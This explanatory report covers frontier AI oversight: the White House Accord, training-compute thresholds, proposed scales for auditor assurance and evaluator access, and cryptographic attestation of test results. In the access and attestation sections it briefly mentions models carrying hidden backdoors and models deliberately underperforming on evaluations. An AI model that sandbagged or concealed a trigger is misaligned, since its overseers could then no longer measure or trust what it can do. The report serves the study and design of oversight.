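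The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, is at least public. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use.
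2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups.

The third layer goes further than either state's law, since both would let a company comply without involving outsiders. But the Accord creates no legal duty, though its text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Mascellino writes that the auditors report to the board, and does not mention reporting to the public. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

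The pledge is also loose enough that companies can meet it in different ways. Anthropic cited the Accord when it announced employee-like access for METR's staff. OpenAI said it fulfilled its commitments under the Accord through agreements with four assessors, each with a limited scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds OpenAI's claim plausible, but notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access on September 12. The Accord may have given OpenAI a commitment that was easier to meet than Altman's.

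A federal law could require outside evaluation. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July 2026, would establish federal oversight of the most advanced models, and its full name includes the words "Independent Evaluation".

### How to estimate training compute

The EU and both states use training compute to identify the most advanced models. Training a dense model such as Chinchilla takes about six operations per parameter per token, or $C \approx 6ND$.

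The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Here are two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3:

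| Parameters | Calculation | Training compute | EU line of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | about 6 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| 405 billion | 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | about 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above |

Neither model reaches the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The smaller model would cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would cross the American threshold at about 41 trillion.

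For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ should count only the active parameters. The model with 650 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, would need only about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the same text, which is well below the EU threshold. A dense model with fewer parameters would be above it. Total parameters would be a much worse trigger for these laws than operations, and would reward developers for choosing one architecture over another.

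The formula also leaves out some later training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from them, and generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token. The EU's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, and California's explicitly includes reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model. As developers use more compute for later training, $6ND$ for pretraining alone will increasingly underestimate the total.

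### The case for a compute threshold

A developer has to reserve chips before it trains a model, so it knows roughly how much computation it will use and can prepare for its legal duties in advance. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computation threshold or learning that it will. A threshold based on a test score would give developers less warning, since nobody knows the score until the model exists.

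Compute figures are also fairly hard to dispute. The EU's form requires both the number of operations and the days that each type of chip ran, so the AI Office can check one against the other. The form's example includes 200,000 days on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if it averages 40% of that, 200,000 days amount to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The AI Office would have reason to question a developer that reported this much chip time but only 10²⁴ operations. Benchmark scores are easier to dispute, because they depend on the harness.

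The strongest defense of the compute threshold is that it only selects models for closer scrutiny. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption, but it has to provide evidence about what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

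### Objections to the threshold

Better training methods make any fixed compute threshold less meaningful. At the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, a model trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations in August 2026 could match one trained with 10²⁵ when the AI Act entered into force two years earlier. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would have to lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities, but would probably have to raise it to cover only the few most advanced models, because developers are using more compute.

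Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, is another way to keep a capable model below a compute threshold. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens from a much stronger model would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, but the small model might gain many of the stronger one's skills. The EU's guidelines partly address this by treating efficient variants of a larger general-purpose model as general-purpose too, but this classification brings only the basic documentation duties. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used over $5 million of computation. That is sensible, but to apply a rule about distillation, regulators need to know where the training text came from.

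The third objection is that training compute excludes the computation a model does when it is used. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, recalled many more obscure facts when it reasoned first, with the same training. A model below the compute threshold could do better on a hard task than one above it if a user paid for more tokens or attempts. The EU's form has a field for the computation a model uses on a sample task, but no legal duty depends on the answer.

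These objections are convincing against using compute to measure capability, but much less so against using it to decide which developers must report. They also apply more strongly to the state laws than to the EU's, because neither state lets its regulator add a capable model that falls below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

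The June executive order avoids all three problems, at least in principle, by testing what a model can do. But the test is classified, so it lacks the main advantages of a compute threshold, which are that developers can work out in advance whether a model will qualify and outsiders can dispute the result. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, suspected that officials had classified the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

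## Proposed levels of access and assurance for outside auditors

Officials classified the hacking benchmark behind the June order, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. In such cases readers have to trust someone who has seen the evidence, and need to know how much that person saw and how much that person took on the company's word. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales, one for an auditor's confidence and one for an evaluator's access.

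### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Assurance Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support | Length and cost |
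|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system, with safeguards on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Key systems and some of their internal workings; samples of training logs; computing records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its own release rules | Months; $1 million or more |
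| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Years; several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Also the hardware, tamper-evident records and sites visited without warning | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

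An auditor at the first level can miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, and cannot discover a model the company hasn't mentioned. An auditor at the second level can catch careless work and cherry-picked results, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. At the third level, the auditor should be able to expose most deliberate concealment. The fourth level draws on arms control, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

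The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead. A company's main product may be well controlled while a riskier model runs internally, or thieves could easily copy the product's parameters and use them without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers meet the first level and that the leading ones reach the second before long. In January they thought the second level would be practical by mid-2026. They thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

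The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. It also mentions the outside review of OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight gpt-oss models, but doesn't clearly give that review a level. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, but Level 1 is the lowest level, so the rating hardly favors METR. METR's later assessment at Anthropic is harder to place because it had the length and interviews of Level 2, but METR couldn't run the unreleased models. An auditor in that position should list the gaps as well as give a level.

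### What other industries have learned

Auditors in other industries routinely see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Brundage and colleagues think AI companies get less scrutiny than makers of consumer products, and note that outside testers often have days with a model, while aviation certification takes months.

Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, under authority delegated by the US aviation regulator. Thirty-nine percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator felt undue pressure from management. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

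Even a well-run financial audit offers only "reasonable assurance", and audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, so the paper reserves claims about deception for its top two levels. Security testing is a more encouraging comparison, because companies hire experts to attack their systems and then work with them to fix the flaws they find.

AI differs from all of these in how often the product changes. An aircraft keeps its certified design until the maker applies to change it, but an AI company can alter a model's instructions or filters overnight. Under the proposal, audit findings would therefore lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on change.

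### What "appropriate access" could mean

The EU's Code of Practice says that outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) matches an Access Level to each phrase. Each level includes the access in those below it.

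| | Access Level 1: best practice | Access Level 2: state of the art | Access Level 3: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers before release; written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Full view of internal activity; custom training objectives; direct tests of the filters |
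| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | Detailed test methods; tool configurations; sampling settings | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; design of the harness |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

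The Code suggests 20 working days for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some evaluators were getting much less than "best practice". Charnock and colleagues worked from public information and accept that others may read the Code differently. Following best practice is also not always enough to comply with the Code.

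Deeper access creates security risks. An evaluator can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and someone with a full view of its internal activity might be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. Leaked details of the safeguards would help attackers. People who evaluate several companies could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers and giving evaluators a restricted interface. They can also use temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms for reading documents. Charnock and colleagues think these measures make Level 2 feasible for frontier companies now. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried Level 3 on a closed model.

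One kind of access can't always replace another. For example, a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. Evaluators would struggle to find it through questions and answers, even if they had the full training data.

The two papers also assign the same kind of access to different levels. An auditor at Assurance Level 1 can see the model's scores for each possible next token, which an evaluator gets only at the higher Access Levels. A report that uses the term "Level 1" therefore needs to name the scale.

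### Both scales applied to one claim

Suppose a company says, "Our model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network on its own."

At Access Level 1, an evaluator turns off the safeguards and makes 50 break-in attempts. All of them fail, but the true success rate could still be nearly 6%. At Access Level 2, the evaluator could train the model on examples of past break-ins and try again. If it then succeeded four times, the claim would be false for anyone able to do the same training.

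Token probabilities help evaluators detect rare events. If a break-in depends on one command that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With token probabilities, the evaluator could detect the risk in far fewer attempts. At Access Level 3, the evaluator could also look for internal signs that the model was underperforming on purpose and check the company's transcripts for unreported successes.

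The Assurance Levels add a different kind of evidence:

- **Level 1:** the auditor found no break-in, within a stated time and budget, on the system the company provided.
- **Level 2:** the auditor also reran some of the company's own tests and confirmed that customers get the same model.
- **Level 3:** the auditor also looked for a stronger version elsewhere in the company and found none.
- **Level 4:** that finding holds even if the company tried to hide one.

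No level establishes "cannot", so the company should claim only that skilled testers failed under stated conditions.

### Proving that a test took place

A company could still report a score of 52% when its model had scored 70%. Technical attestation could prevent this without anyone having to see the model, by providing cryptographic evidence that a particular computer ran a stated test on a stated model and got a stated result.

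A model's name can't serve as the identifier. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, found that it had become too agreeable and reversed the change within four days, all under the same name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) checked the identifying code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers, making 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, was stable enough to tie a finding to one system.

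Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to do better with an enclave, a sealed and encrypted area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a record of both.
2. The company and the auditor check the signature. The company then sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material.
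3. The enclave runs the test and computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model and of the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the result, and the enclave publishes it.

In symbols, the attestation is

$$A=\mathrm{Sign}_k\big(P,\;h(M),\;h(T),\;R\big)$$

where $P$ is the record of the enclave's software, $M$ the model, $T$ the test's code and questions, and $R$ the result. The function $h$ computes the fingerprint, and $k$ is the hardware's secret key. Changing a single parameter changes $h(M)$. Customers can benefit too if the product runs in an enclave that refuses to load a model with a different fingerprint.

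The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, which leaves out the cost of the enclave itself. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to about five times.

The model had to be compressed to fit, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the graphics chip. An attestation of the compressed model's score would be genuine but would understate what the full model can do.

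Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation from May and found evaluation tools at Amazon's Bedrock, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, but none of the three signs the results cryptographically. Ansari expects attested use of models to be feasible within two or three years, and attributes its absence more to vendors' product decisions than to missing technology. That estimate may be optimistic for the largest models, because the enclave technology Schnabl and colleagues reviewed in 2025 couldn't span several graphics chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would verify a computation mathematically without revealing the model, are probably five to ten years away.

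Attestation would stop a company from inventing a score or secretly swapping the model. It would not show that the questions were good, that the harness elicited the model's full capability or that the model did not deliberately underperform. Nor would it reveal a stronger model that the company never submitted. A company could also test many versions and publish only the best result, unless the auditor controls how often the test runs or sees every result.

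The signed statement must also cover everything that affects the score. The statement in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers the model's standing instructions as well as its parameters, and for a test of an agent it would also need to cover the harness. Outsiders must also trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. If an AI company controlled its own chips and signing keys, outsiders would again have to trust the company's own claims.

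### Objections to outside audits

There are too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for each audit and bring in specialists, such as security testers and accounting firms. They would also train and accredit academics. They think these steps could supply enough people for the lower levels but not for the highest. They warn that requiring more audits than the field can do well would encourage corner-cutting, so any legal requirement would have to grow with the supply of auditors.

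Payment is a harder problem. An auditor whose client chooses and pays them has a reason to please the client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, from a fund run by regulators, or through an industry levy. Insurers would want accurate findings because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but some already refuse to cover harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular alternative, though they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Their answer on payment is their weakest, because their own third level requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

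Auditors who take no money from a company can still lose their independence, because they need its goodwill to get access again. The paper's remedies include standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose fees came equally from six frontier companies would get about 17% from each, and the paper concedes that AI may need a higher limit.

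They would also create a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, which would address the main weakness of METR's redacted findings. But it would need government backing, which they expect to take time.

Finally, an audit can give false reassurance. Many people believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, and they may read an AI audit the same way. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its level, what it left out and when its conclusions stop being valid. This should help careful readers, but Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions wouldn't call a Level 1 review an audit at all, so using the word invites the misunderstanding they want to prevent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research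 on auditing AI systems, finds that more than 66% of the audits it covers are concepts or proposals, and that over half of the documents don't specify the auditor's role.

An audit could also find every record in order at a company whose staff no longer understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that no existing proposal it examines, including the four Assurance Levels, would test whether staff understand the work. This gap will matter more as AI systems do more of the research that auditors ask staff to explain.
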